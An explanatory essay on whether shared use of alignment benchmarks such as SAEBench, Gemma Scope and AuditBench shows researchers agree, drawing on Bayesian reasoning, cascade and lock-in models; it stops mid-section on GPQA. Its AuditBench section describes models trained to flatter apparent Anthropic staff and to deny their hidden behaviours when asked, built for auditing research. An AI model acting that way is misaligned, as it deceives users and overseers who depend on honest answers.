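# Whether benchmark adoption in alignment research reflects consensus, convenience or lab influence

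## What does it mean for alignment researchers to share a benchmark?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. Much of the work is inventing methods to train models, read their internal workings, or question them for hidden flaws. To show that a new method beats an old one, researchers usually run both on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, data or models with a scoring rule. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark more narrowly, as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. That definition fits an exam for chatbots, but the fixed part of an alignment benchmark is sometimes a collection of models.

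Teams sometimes report results on the same benchmark because they agree on what to measure. But they may also use it because it is free, because reviewers ask for it, or because a large AI company built it, so widespread use alone doesn't show that the field agrees.

In the strict sense, researchers adopt a benchmark when they use one they did not build. Citing or praising it does not count. Researchers also adopt released artifacts that are not benchmarks. A released artifact is a set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a neural network), data or code that others can download and run, and it may come without a scoring rule.

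### Sparse autoencoders and their missing answer key

A language model turns each fragment of text into long lists of numbers called activation vectors, one at each layer. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), which announced a large set of interpretability tools, gives the usual explanation that a single neuron tends to be active for many unrelated features, so each activation is a mixture of features. It adds that the mixture should contain only a few features at a time. A model writing about omelettes will draw on what it has learned about eggs, and probably not on relativity.

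A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that exploits this by rewriting an activation vector as a few active features, in the hope that each is interpretable. In a two-dimensional example, the vector is x = (3, 4) and the SAE's dictionary holds three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The encoder, the first half of the SAE, computes how strongly x points along each direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the products, which gives 3, 4 and 5. It then sets every value below a threshold to zero. With a threshold of 4.5, the result is 0, 0 and 5, so one feature out of three is active. The decoder multiplies each direction by its value and adds the results, which recovers the original vector: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4).

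Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the technical paper behind the announcement, write the general form as

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

where f(x) is the list of feature values, x̂ is the reconstructed vector, the W and b terms are learned weights, and σ is the step that sets small values to zero. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty of λ for each active feature. In the toy case, the feature values (0, 0, 5) and (3, 4, 0) both reconstruct x perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2λ for the second, so training favours the single feature.

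An SAE learns its features without labels, so researchers work out what a feature means afterwards by reading the passages of text that activate it. One feature in Gemma Scope responded to "nail" in "hit the nail on the head" and to "hot" in "hot cakes", and the researchers concluded that it had to do with idioms.

In the toy case, the SAE learned one feature because one incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two. This doesn't establish whether the language model represents (3, 4) as one feature or two, and no one has a list of a real model's features to check against. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) says that because the "true features" are unknown, the field relies on proxy metrics, which researchers can compute and hope will rise and fall with an SAE's real quality.

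The oldest proxy is the training objective itself, accurate reconstruction from few features, but it can mislead. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary and one active feature at a time could in theory reconstruct everything without explaining anything. They also describe a subtler failure, in which a feature for "starts with S" might respond to 95% of the words that start with S but skip an arbitrary 5%, because the pressure to use few features has moved those words to some other feature.

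Two of the recurring cases below come from this line of work. Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's free suite of SAEs for its open Gemma models, with more than 400 SAEs in the main 2024 release. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) announced a second suite, which covers every size of the later Gemma 3. As a released artifact, Gemma Scope gives researchers SAEs to study but no rule for ranking them.

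SAEBench is a 2025 suite of eight metrics for comparing SAEs. The metrics test, for example, whether a few features are enough to detect a named concept, and whether a language model can predict from a feature's description when that feature will be active. Its builders also trained more than 200 SAEs to go with it, so SAEBench is both a benchmark and an artifact. Chanin calls it the de facto standard, but reports in the same paper that two of its metrics are unreliable.

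### Model organisms and AuditBench

Alignment auditing means investigating a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. An auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model cannot tell whether the model is sound or the method is weak. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models they train to have a known flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 such models in *AuditBench*, with most of the work coming from Anthropic and its fellowship programme. They implanted 14 behaviours, using four training recipes for each. One behaviour is to give glowing feedback to anyone who appears to work at Anthropic and to treat everyone else normally. The researchers then trained the models not to admit to their behaviours when asked.

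An investigator agent, itself a language model, questions the target with the help of the auditing tool being tested. It then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judges whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool, and the success rate is the tool's score.

AuditBench thus has an answer key that SAE research lacks, because its builders know which flaws they planted, but the key covers only those flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training recipe so that their results would depend less on any single one, and found that some recipes made the hidden behaviours much easier to detect than others. It is a further question how well success on any of these recipes predicts success on a flaw that arose by accident.

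### What people count when they count adoption

There is no central record of who runs which benchmark. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, studied the uptake of 31 safety benchmarks for language models and state that adoption "cannot be directly measured". Like everyone else, they used proxies instead. Researchers use at least six proxies for adoption, and these measure different things.

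Citations are the most common substitute for measuring use, and they overstate it. The best evidence comes from software engineering, where *Standing on Shoulders or Feet?* (2021) traced 1,169 citations of 81 papers whose purpose was to publish a dataset. Only 440 of the citations came from work that used the data. Some of that use was by the datasets' own creators, which is not adoption in the strict sense, and for 15 of the 81 papers the creators were the only users.

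Review articles inflate the figure further. *LAND* (2026) examined 423 datasets for brain-inspired computing and found that most of the citations in a given year came from large reviews, while the median paper cited a single dataset. Citations can also miss use altogether, because 37 of those datasets had no introductory academic paper for users to cite. Neither study concerns alignment, and the proportions may well differ there, but the mechanism is not specific to the fields studied.

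GitHub, the main site for sharing code, lets users star a project to compliment or bookmark it. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier work that found only a moderate correlation between stars and actual use. It also identifies about six million stars, from July 2019 to December 2024, that looked bought or otherwise faked. Fraud is probably a minor worry for alignment benchmarks. The more ordinary weakness is that people can star a benchmark with one click and never run it. Among the benchmarks that Chu and colleagues studied, the rank correlation between stars per day and citations per day was 0.47, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A list of the most popular safety benchmarks would therefore look rather different depending on whether it used stars or citations.

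Downloads seem closer to use, since people rarely download a large file without intending to use it, but download counts don't show how many people did so. Gemma Scope's weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, every web request for certain files in a model's folder counts as a download, including requests that fetch only a file's header. *Publisher Analytics*, the company's guide for publishers, adds that repeat downloads by one user are counted separately. A script that reloads a model every morning for a month can therefore add thirty to the total, while a company that downloads the model once and copies it to a hundred employees adds one. Publishers on the top business plan can buy detailed request logs, so the organisation that released an artifact may know much more about its use than the public does.

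Results reported in papers come closest to the definition of adoption, because somebody must have run the benchmark to get them. Collecting them is slow. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) had to separate papers that reported results from papers that only cited a benchmark, and found 79 preprints with results on one robotics test, LIBERO, in March 2026 alone. Even this count leaves out unpublished and abandoned projects, and, as Jiang and colleagues note, authors choose which benchmarks to report.

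Papers that name the same benchmark can also use different procedures. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the general-knowledge test MMLU because the evaluators ran different software. Authorship also needs checking, since researchers may be using a benchmark they helped create. Chanin's paper reports results for SAEBench's metrics on a Gemma Scope SAE, but Chanin also co-wrote SAEBench, so only the use of Gemma Scope counts as adopting someone else's work.

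Mentions in model announcements influence the press and governments. Desai and colleagues checked which of the 56 benchmarks in their study appeared in recent commercial releases. MMLU appeared in the announcements of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others. For GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, BBQ was the only social bias benchmark that the developer reported. This measure is nearly useless for the running cases. An announcement gives scores for a finished model, whereas SAEBench scores interpretability tools and AuditBench scores auditing methods, so their absence would not be a sign of neglect.

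The remaining use is in a lab's own decisions, such as whether a model is safe to release. This is arguably the most important use and the one outsiders see least. A published benchmark is a poor guide even to the practice of the lab that helped build it. In the blog post introducing AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues mention that their investigator agent differs from the one Anthropic uses internally.

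Several projects have tried to build a common record of benchmark results. Papers with Code, a site that hosted some 1,500 leaderboards, shut down in July 2025, though its data remains public, according to a guide by the course provider Coursera. Batzner and colleagues have since launched a volunteer-filled repository of results from 2,273 benchmarks in 31 formats. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) presents a monitoring tool that covers 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results and has exposed systematic gaps in what evaluators disclose. Both projects record model scores, which are useful for finding out how a model did on a test but much less useful for finding out how many independent teams chose the test, or why.

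### Four explanations for shared use

Even if a careful survey solved the counting problem and showed that most teams in some area used one benchmark, there would still be four competing explanations for why they used it.

Under the consensus explanation, researchers use the benchmark because each judges, on the evidence, that it measures something that matters. Under the convenience explanation, they use it because it is easier to use than the alternatives. Under the reviewer explanation, they use it because they expect reviewers to demand it. Under the lab-influence explanation, they use it because a frontier lab built, promoted or rewards it. Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

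Several of these explanations can hold at once, even for one person. A doctoral student may think SAEBench's metrics are good, be glad that the code already exists, and expect a reviewer to ask for the numbers anyway. The explanations can also overlap. For example, Gemma Scope is free to its users because Google DeepMind paid to train it, so its convenience is a form of lab influence. It is useful to ask how much each explanation contributes to a given benchmark's adoption, and whether researchers would keep using the benchmark if one of them no longer applied.

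Why researchers share a benchmark matters most to people who cannot judge it themselves. A funder choosing between another SAE project and a first project on a less familiar approach may take a shared benchmark as a sign that the SAE direction is settled. A newcomer looking for a topic may do the same, and their papers will then add to the benchmark's use. Jiang and colleagues warn that a benchmark used this heavily becomes "the field's definition of progress". Chanin explains that each new SAE design builds on whichever variant scored best before, so if the scores measure quality poorly, effort goes into changes that only look like improvements.

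The adoption of SAEBench does not show that researchers had agreed on how to measure the quality of an SAE. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was "no consensus on what constitutes a reliable metric" for it. Karvonen and colleagues combined eight metrics in SAEBench because no single ideal one existed. In May 2026, Chanin called SAEBench the de facto standard.

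## How strongly does shared use show that researchers agree?

A field can share a benchmark without agreeing on what to measure, as happened with SAEBench, but shared use may still be some evidence of agreement. Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much, and in its odds form it reads

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how plausible a hypothesis is before an observation, and the posterior odds measure how plausible it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the observation is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

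### Twenty groups that use one benchmark

Suppose twenty research groups use a benchmark, and an observer wants to know whether they judge it valid, meaning that they think its scores measure what its builders say they do. In this simplified example, either all the groups judge it valid or none do. A group that judges it valid uses it with probability 0.6, since even a good benchmark doesn't suit every project. A group that doesn't judge it valid uses it with probability 0.3, for some other reason. The observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that all the groups judge it valid.

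Each group's use has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.3, or 2. If the groups choose independently, the ratios multiply, so twenty groups give a combined ratio of 2^20, or about a million. This raises the observer's odds from 1:4 to about 260,000:1. Few people do this calculation explicitly, but similar reasoning is probably why people assume that a popular benchmark must be a good one.

Real groups do not choose independently. They hire each other's students, copy each other's code and read the same papers. Statisticians have a formula for how many independent choices would carry as much information as n correlated ones:

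n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two groups' choices after accounting for whether the groups judge the benchmark valid. With twenty groups and r = 0.5, the formula gives 20/10.5, or about 1.9 effective choices. The likelihood ratio is then 2^1.9, about 3.7, and the observer's probability rises to 48%. Adding more groups barely helps because n_eff can never exceed 1/r, so at r = 0.5 even a thousand groups would count as fewer than two effective choices.

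In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found a loss of about this size among language models. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. The correlation among research groups could be much lower or higher. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed more generally that dependent sources are worth a smaller number of independent ones when their errors follow a normal distribution, and that the upper limit on their precision tends to be remarkably low.

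The figure of 3.7 is only a heuristic, because the formula describes the precision of an average and may not give the right exponent for a likelihood ratio. The correct ratio depends on how the correlation arises as well as on its size. If a coin toss decides whether all twenty groups copy a single group or each chooses alone, any two choices have a correlation of 0.5, as before, but the exact likelihood ratio for twenty uses is very close to 2.

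Convenience weakens the inference even if the groups choose independently. Suppose someone releases a free artifact that makes the benchmark very easy to run, much as Gemma Scope made SAEs easy to obtain. Groups that don't judge the benchmark valid now use it with probability 0.55 instead of 0.3. Each use then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.55, or about 1.09, and twenty uses together give a factor of only about 5.7, which brings the observer to 59%. If the choices are also correlated at 0.5, the heuristic gives a factor of about 1.2, which barely changes the observer's estimate.

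### The groups that did not use it

These calculations count only the groups that used the benchmark. Suppose fifty groups could have used it and thirty did not. With the original probabilities and independent choices, a group that judges the benchmark valid has a 0.4 probability of not using it, compared with 0.7 for a group that doesn't judge it valid. Each abstention therefore multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. Twenty-five abstentions are enough to cancel twenty uses. Thirty turn the factor of a million into about 1/19, so the twenty uses and thirty abstentions together are fairly strong evidence against agreement.

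If all fifty groups judged the benchmark valid, about thirty would use it. If none did, about fifteen would. Twenty is closer to fifteen, so it fits the second case better. Assuming that the groups are unanimous is artificial, so the observer can instead estimate the share that judges the benchmark valid. The best fit to twenty users out of fifty is one third, because a third of the groups with a 0.6 probability of using it and two thirds with a 0.3 probability average out to 0.4.

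Researchers who could have used a benchmark but didn't are hard to identify, because authors list the benchmarks they ran and seldom the ones they considered and rejected. Deciding who could have used a benchmark also takes judgement. A team that trains SAEs but doesn't report SAEBench scores belongs in the count, while a team that has never trained an SAE probably doesn't. If the count includes few teams besides the benchmark's users, it will almost automatically show agreement.

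### When another explanation is enough

An observer often learns one cause of a benchmark's use, such as free code, and must then judge how likely the other causes are. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary tropical fever that three types of mosquito carry. Diagnosing the fever raises the probability that each type bit the patient. If a test then shows that an infected mosquito of one type bit the patient, the probabilities for the other two fall. If a bite from that type always causes the fever, they fall all the way back to what they were before the diagnosis. Psychologists and computer scientists call this drop "explaining away".

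The same reasoning applies to a research group. Suppose, again as an invented case, that a group has a 50% chance of judging a benchmark valid and, independently, a 50% chance of already having the code installed. The group uses the benchmark if at least one of these is true, and not otherwise. Three of the four equally likely combinations lead to use, and the group judges the benchmark valid in two of those three. Seeing the group use the benchmark therefore raises the probability that it judges the benchmark valid from 50% to 67%. Learning that the code was already installed lowers the probability back to 50%, because two combinations remain and the group judges the benchmark valid in only one of them.

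However, the probability that the group agrees does not drop below 50%. Because the code was already installed, the group's use of the benchmark is no longer evidence that its members agree, but the installed code isn't evidence that they disagree. Similarly, a benchmark being free is a reason to ignore its popularity, but it doesn't show whether users believe in the benchmark.

Most causes are weaker than this. If each cause alone leads to use 60% of the time, and the two work independently, a group with both uses the benchmark with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. Learning that a group uses the benchmark then raises the probability that it judged the benchmark favourably to 71%. Learning that the group also has the code installed lowers that probability to 58%, so use is still some evidence of a favourable judgement.

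The result also depends on the causes being unrelated. Cruz and colleagues point out that if two types of mosquito seldom bite but nearly always bite together, evidence of one bite can make the other more likely. Similarly, developers may take the trouble to write good software for a benchmark because they think it measures something important, which would make ease of use a weak sign of quality. But ease of use would not indicate quality if a company released the software mainly to promote its own models. Cruz and colleagues also report that people who learn of one cause tend to lower their belief in the other, but by less than the probabilities require, so someone who knows that a benchmark is free may still read too much into its popularity.

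### Copying without pressure

Two papers published in 1992 showed how sensible people trying to choose well can end up copying one another. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, mentions researchers who take up a "hot" topic as one possible case. In the paper's main example, 100 people choose between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows there is a 51% chance that A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Each person also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first.

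That person goes to A. The next person has a tip for B but infers from the first person's choice that they had a tip for A. The two tips cancel out, leaving the 51% chance that A is better, so the second person goes to A as well. They would have gone to A whatever their tip was, so their choice gives the third person no new information. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second and also goes to A, as does everyone after them. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

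Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often such runs go wrong. In their basic model, an option is good or bad with equal probability, and people decide one after another whether to adopt it. Everyone sees all the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. Everyone also gets a private signal that is right with probability p. For a benchmark, the signal might be a group's own quick check of whether the scores make sense. The model then runs as follows:

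1. Group 1 adopts if its signal is good and rejects if it is bad.
2. Group 2 can tell from this what group 1's signal was. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If the signals conflict, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin.
3. If groups 1 and 2 both adopted, group 3 adopts even if its own signal is bad, because two adoptions outweigh one signal. If they split, their choices cancel and group 3 starts afresh, just as group 1 did.
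4. Once group 3 has ignored its own signal, its choice reveals nothing. Group 4 faces the same evidence as group 3 and also adopts, as do all the groups after it.

In an information cascade, groups follow earlier choices regardless of their own private signals. Two adoptions at the start produce a cascade of adoption, and two rejections produce a cascade of rejection. If each signal is right with probability p, the probability that no cascade has begun after n groups (for even n) is (p − p²)^(n/2), which is below 0.1% after ten groups even when the signals are barely more accurate than coin tosses. With p = 0.75, the groups settle on the right choice 81% of the time. If twenty groups pooled their signals and went with the majority, they would be right about 99% of the time.

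By Bayes' rule, at p = 0.75, seeing the first two groups in a cascade adopt the benchmark multiplies the odds that it is good by 4.2. Seeing the next eighteen adopt it leaves the odds unchanged. If all twenty groups had followed their own signals, each adoption would have tripled the odds, multiplying them by about 3.5 billion in total. An outsider who sees twenty adoptions cannot tell which of these situations produced them.

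The groups in a cascade agree in a limited sense, since each has concluded that the benchmark is probably good and would say so in a survey. But the consensus explanation holds only if each group judged the benchmark on the evidence, and most of them set their own evidence aside.

A cascade can start even sooner when one group has better information than the rest. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that if the first person's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person defers to it and the whole cascade depends on that one signal. A frontier lab that tried a benchmark early could start a cascade this way without pressuring anyone.

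A cascade rests on so little information that a little more can end it. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that one public signal slightly weaker than a single person's private signal can break a cascade of any length. They calculate that if each private signal has a 75% chance of being correct, an average of ten public signals per thousand people raises the chance of ending in the right cascade from 81% to 98%. They suggest that a cascade may have formed and broken in a New Mexico village with 84 corn growers. The share planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers disliked the taste.

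The model fits research imperfectly. In it, people see only what others did, but researchers also publish their reasons and their failed checks. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can see each other's signals, a long enough run of contrary evidence changes their behaviour. People in the model must also either adopt or reject, while a research group can run three of SAEBench's eight metrics and explain why it skipped the others. Chari and Kehoe (2002), in *On the Robustness of Herds*, report that herds disappear from the basic model if people can invest any amount instead of all or nothing, but argue that herds can still form if people can choose when to act.

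In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people see both adoptions and rejections, and the number of adoptions minus the number of rejections is all that each person needs to know. Research groups see adoptions in print but hardly ever see rejections, which probably makes benchmarks look better supported than they are.

### The value of a comparable score

Researchers may also adopt a popular benchmark because its popularity makes it more useful. A score on SAEBench means little until other teams have published scores to compare it with. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives a parallel from railways, where a track gauge is worth more to a company if more of the connecting lines use it.

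Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled what happens when adoption itself adds value. Newcomers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A newcomer's payoff is the value they place on a technology by itself plus a bonus for each existing user. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a later exposition, derives the point of no return. Someone who prefers B will choose A once

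n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of existing users, a and b are the values this person places on A and B by themselves, and s is the bonus per user.

Suppose each research group chooses between benchmarks A and B. Every group values its favourite at 4.5 points more than the other, and each existing user adds one point to a benchmark's value. While the benchmarks are close, each group picks its favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one at random. Once either benchmark leads by five, every later group chooses it. Each has an even chance of winning if they start level, but A's chance rises to 80% if it starts three users ahead, perhaps because its builders have three friendly groups nearby. Arthur proved that when adoption adds value like this, one technology must eventually win, and it is not necessarily the better one. He also found that expectations can make lock-in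 more likely. For example, a doctoral student might pick the benchmark that others will probably be using next year.

Researchers' use of a benchmark reflects their judgement of it less under lock-in than in a cascade. In a cascade, people believe that the popular option is probably better, whereas under lock-in half of the newcomers still think that the losing benchmark is the better measure but use the winner anyway. Their choice is reasonable, because being able to compare results is a real benefit. But it shows only that they agree on the value of having a common benchmark, and almost any benchmark could have filled that role.

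Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that the kind of conformity Arthur describes grows more robust as more people join, while a cascade of a million people is no more robust than a cascade of three. So evidence of a flaw might quickly end a cascade but leave a locked-in benchmark in place.

### When agreement is evidence

Even if a survey found that researchers sincerely judge a benchmark valid, an outsider would still have to decide whether to believe them. The philosopher Boaz Miller argues in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that an outsider may infer knowledge from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The rival explanations are luck, shared bias, shared misleading evidence, and agreement for reasons unrelated to truth. As an example of the last, Miller cites a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists involved hid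 major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

Miller sets three conditions, each a matter of degree, for ruling out such explanations. The people who agree must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Their consensus must rest on several kinds of evidence that all appear to support the same conclusion. And they must be socially diverse, including in their sources of funding. Miller defends this last condition with a thought experiment in which many kinds of study all find that passive smoking is harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have helped fund all of them.

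A benchmark can easily be widely used without showing that researchers agree. Its users may mean different things by "interpretable". Their papers may all rely on the same metrics, so that many results provide only one kind of evidence. The researchers may also depend on the same few companies for models, tools and salaries.

Other philosophers disagree about how much diversity can achieve by itself. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, holds that shared knowledge must explain a consensus better than rival explanations do. According to Miller, Tucker thinks that a large, uncoerced group with no shared bias is unlikely to agree by accident. Tucker was arguing against Miriam Solomon, who had concluded from the history of science that scientists with different motives often arrive at the same theory. Miller sides with Solomon and gives the example of stomach ulcers. Doctors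 blamed ulcers on excess acid for about thirty years after a prominent scientist published an apparent refutation of the bacterial theory in 1954. The scientist's reputation, the accepted view that bacteria could not survive in the stomach, and drug companies' interest in selling antacids all helped the mistake persist.

Solomon's argument applies to benchmarks. A student might use one because it is free, a postdoc because reviewers expect it, and a company researcher because a manager likes it. They share no single bias, so an observer who tested each of these explanations separately might find that none accounts for most of the use, and wrongly conclude that agreement does.

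A stricter view is that additional agreement adds evidence only when it is independent. On Alvin Goldman's test, as Miller presents it, a second person's agreement counts only if that person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's followers fail the test, since they would agree either way. Barnett (2019), in *Belief dependence*, argues that if an observer could have known for certain that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief is no stronger evidence than one of them believing it alone. This may be why a little dissent can be reassuring. Dellsén (2021), in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that, for a layperson, a consensus with some dissenters is often stronger evidence than unanimity. Dissenters show that people could disagree, which is hard to know about a benchmark that everybody reports.

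The best objection to requiring independence is that much good science would not meet the requirement. Miller points out that researchers improve their conclusions by arguing with one another, and that large groups divide up the work and rely on each other's results. Both practices make researchers' beliefs depend on one another, yet seem to make those beliefs more trustworthy. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, distinguishes two senses of independence, deciding for oneself and having a different perspective. Wright considers both valuable because they lead to more criticism before a mistaken consensus can form.

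Goldman's own test is compatible with this reply, because it requires only that a person's agreement depend on the truth. Suppose a group hears about a benchmark from a colleague, checks its scores against cases where the answer is known, and keeps using it with probability 0.9 if it is valid and 0.45 if it is not. The group did not find the benchmark independently, but its decision to keep it still doubles the odds that the benchmark is valid. If a group would have kept the benchmark regardless of the check's result, its decision is no evidence of validity, even if it found the benchmark by itself.

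## What could researchers who share a benchmark be agreeing about?

The consensus explanation is most convincing when a benchmark's users have good reason to trust it. People who run a benchmark see its questions and odd results, and may lose months of work if it measures the wrong thing. Their shared use of it could therefore reflect many separate, well-informed judgements.

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that became the standard test of image recognition, is probably the best example. From 2010 to 2015, researchers cut the reported error rate on it from 28.2% to 3.57%. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) reviews whether this was real progress. When Recht and colleagues recreated the dataset with new photographs in 2019, existing models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. That year Kornblith and colleagues also found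 almost the same ranking when they tested 16 models on other image collections. A researcher who used ImageNet to decide which of two models classified images better would usually have been right.

Statisticians recommend locking test data away, since researchers who can see it may end up fitting their models to it, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* remarks that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". The reassuring checks on ImageNet suggest that researchers were right to trust it, but they can't be the reason researchers adopted it, because they came about seven years after it had become central to the field.

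### Four possible agreements

Researchers who sincerely endorse a benchmark may still be endorsing different claims about it. There are at least four, shown here for AuditBench.

| Claim | What it means for AuditBench | What someone who accepts it may still doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The problem matters | Hidden behaviours in models are worth finding | Whether planted behaviours are a good way to study them |
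| The score measures it | A tool's success rate reflects how well it uncovers hidden behaviour | Whether raising the rate is the best use of effort |
| A higher score is progress | A tool that raises the rate brings reliable audits closer | Whether the rate is accurate for real models |
| A common yardstick is useful | Teams can compare tools if they all test them on the same 56 models | All of the above |

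ImageNet's users had better grounds for the third claim than for the second. Models made more errors on new photographs but kept their ranking, so a higher score was a sign of progress even though it was a poor estimate of the model's error rate elsewhere.

A score can also measure a property in one comparison and fail to measure it in another. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the Brier score, which researchers use to test calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09 and the second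 has 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. The first model scores better only because it is more accurate.

Across the language models that Ren and colleagues tested, better Brier scores correlated strongly with higher accuracy (0.955). The researchers note that the score may still isolate calibration when comparing calibration techniques on a single model. Two teams could therefore both report Brier scores while only one measured calibration.

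The second claim also has weaker and stronger versions. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that bolder conclusions need more of them. They write about benchmarks for prediction, but their scheme also fits AuditBench. If a tool raises the success rate on the 56 models, the most cautious conclusion is that it would do the same on new models with similar planted behaviours. A bolder conclusion is that it would do well on other auditing benchmarks, and a still bolder one is that it finds hidden behaviour in general. Deciding that a lab should rely on the tool before releasing a model also requires judging how bad its mistakes would be. Two researchers can publish the same success rate and disagree about which of these conclusions it justifies.

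### Agreeing on a yardstick without a theory

Agreement on the fourth claim can be enough to organise a field. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, use 45 interviews, archives and 90,000 papers to trace how this happened in AI. The field's founders, who met at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, never agreed on what intelligence was. John McCarthy thought that reasoning followed the rules of logic, while Marvin Minsky thought that intelligence emerged from many interacting modules. They also had no shared standard for judging theories, since some researchers wanted theories that resembled the brain and others wanted mathematically elegant ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the leading groups for decades with few conditions and little ability to judge the results.

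In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed a competition in speech recognition. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not encountered, the most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. The first contest, in 1987, matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical model from the company BBN. Theory-driven linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly, and statistical models won decisively the next year against a larger field. Counting correct words settled a dispute that years of argument had not, even though researchers knew it was a crude measure that ignored meaning and treated trivial words like important ones.

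Koch and Peterson conclude that ranking systems by accuracy let machine learning flourish "without forming consensus on the best approach to AI". In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers who favoured decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks disagreed about what made a method good but competed on the same tests. One speech researcher complained that formal evaluation was "like being in first grade again", but some had little choice about the tests because money was scarce and DARPA was offering it.

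A shared benchmark can also produce agreement rather than result from it. In Koch and Peterson's data, papers on deep learning (the use of large neural networks) surged from 2013, while research on the alternatives stagnated. They argue that benchmarks encouraged this narrowing because the safest way to get a publishable score was to make a small change to the leading method. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning's opacity made it harder to judge work in any other way, which increased the reliance on benchmarks. Publication counts can't show how much of the shift benchmarks caused, since large datasets and fast graphics chips arrived at about the same time, and Koch and Peterson give these much of the credit. But an observer in 2018 who saw researchers using the same method and the same benchmarks could easily have assumed that agreement on the method had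 led to the shared benchmarks, when the benchmarks had helped produce that agreement.

### How GPQA changed purpose

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, was built to help with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot easily check the answers. To study this problem, researchers need questions that have known answers but are too hard for the person supervising. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field got 65% of GPQA's questions right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with 25% for guessing, even though they had full use of the web and spent an average of more than half an hour on each question.

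That gap allows an experiment in which a non-expert questions a model about a chemistry problem and then chooses an answer, and the experimenters check whether the model helped or misled the non-expert. If some method of questioning raised non-experts' accuracy from 34% to, say, 60%, the improvement would measure how well the method works, separately from the model's own score on the questions.

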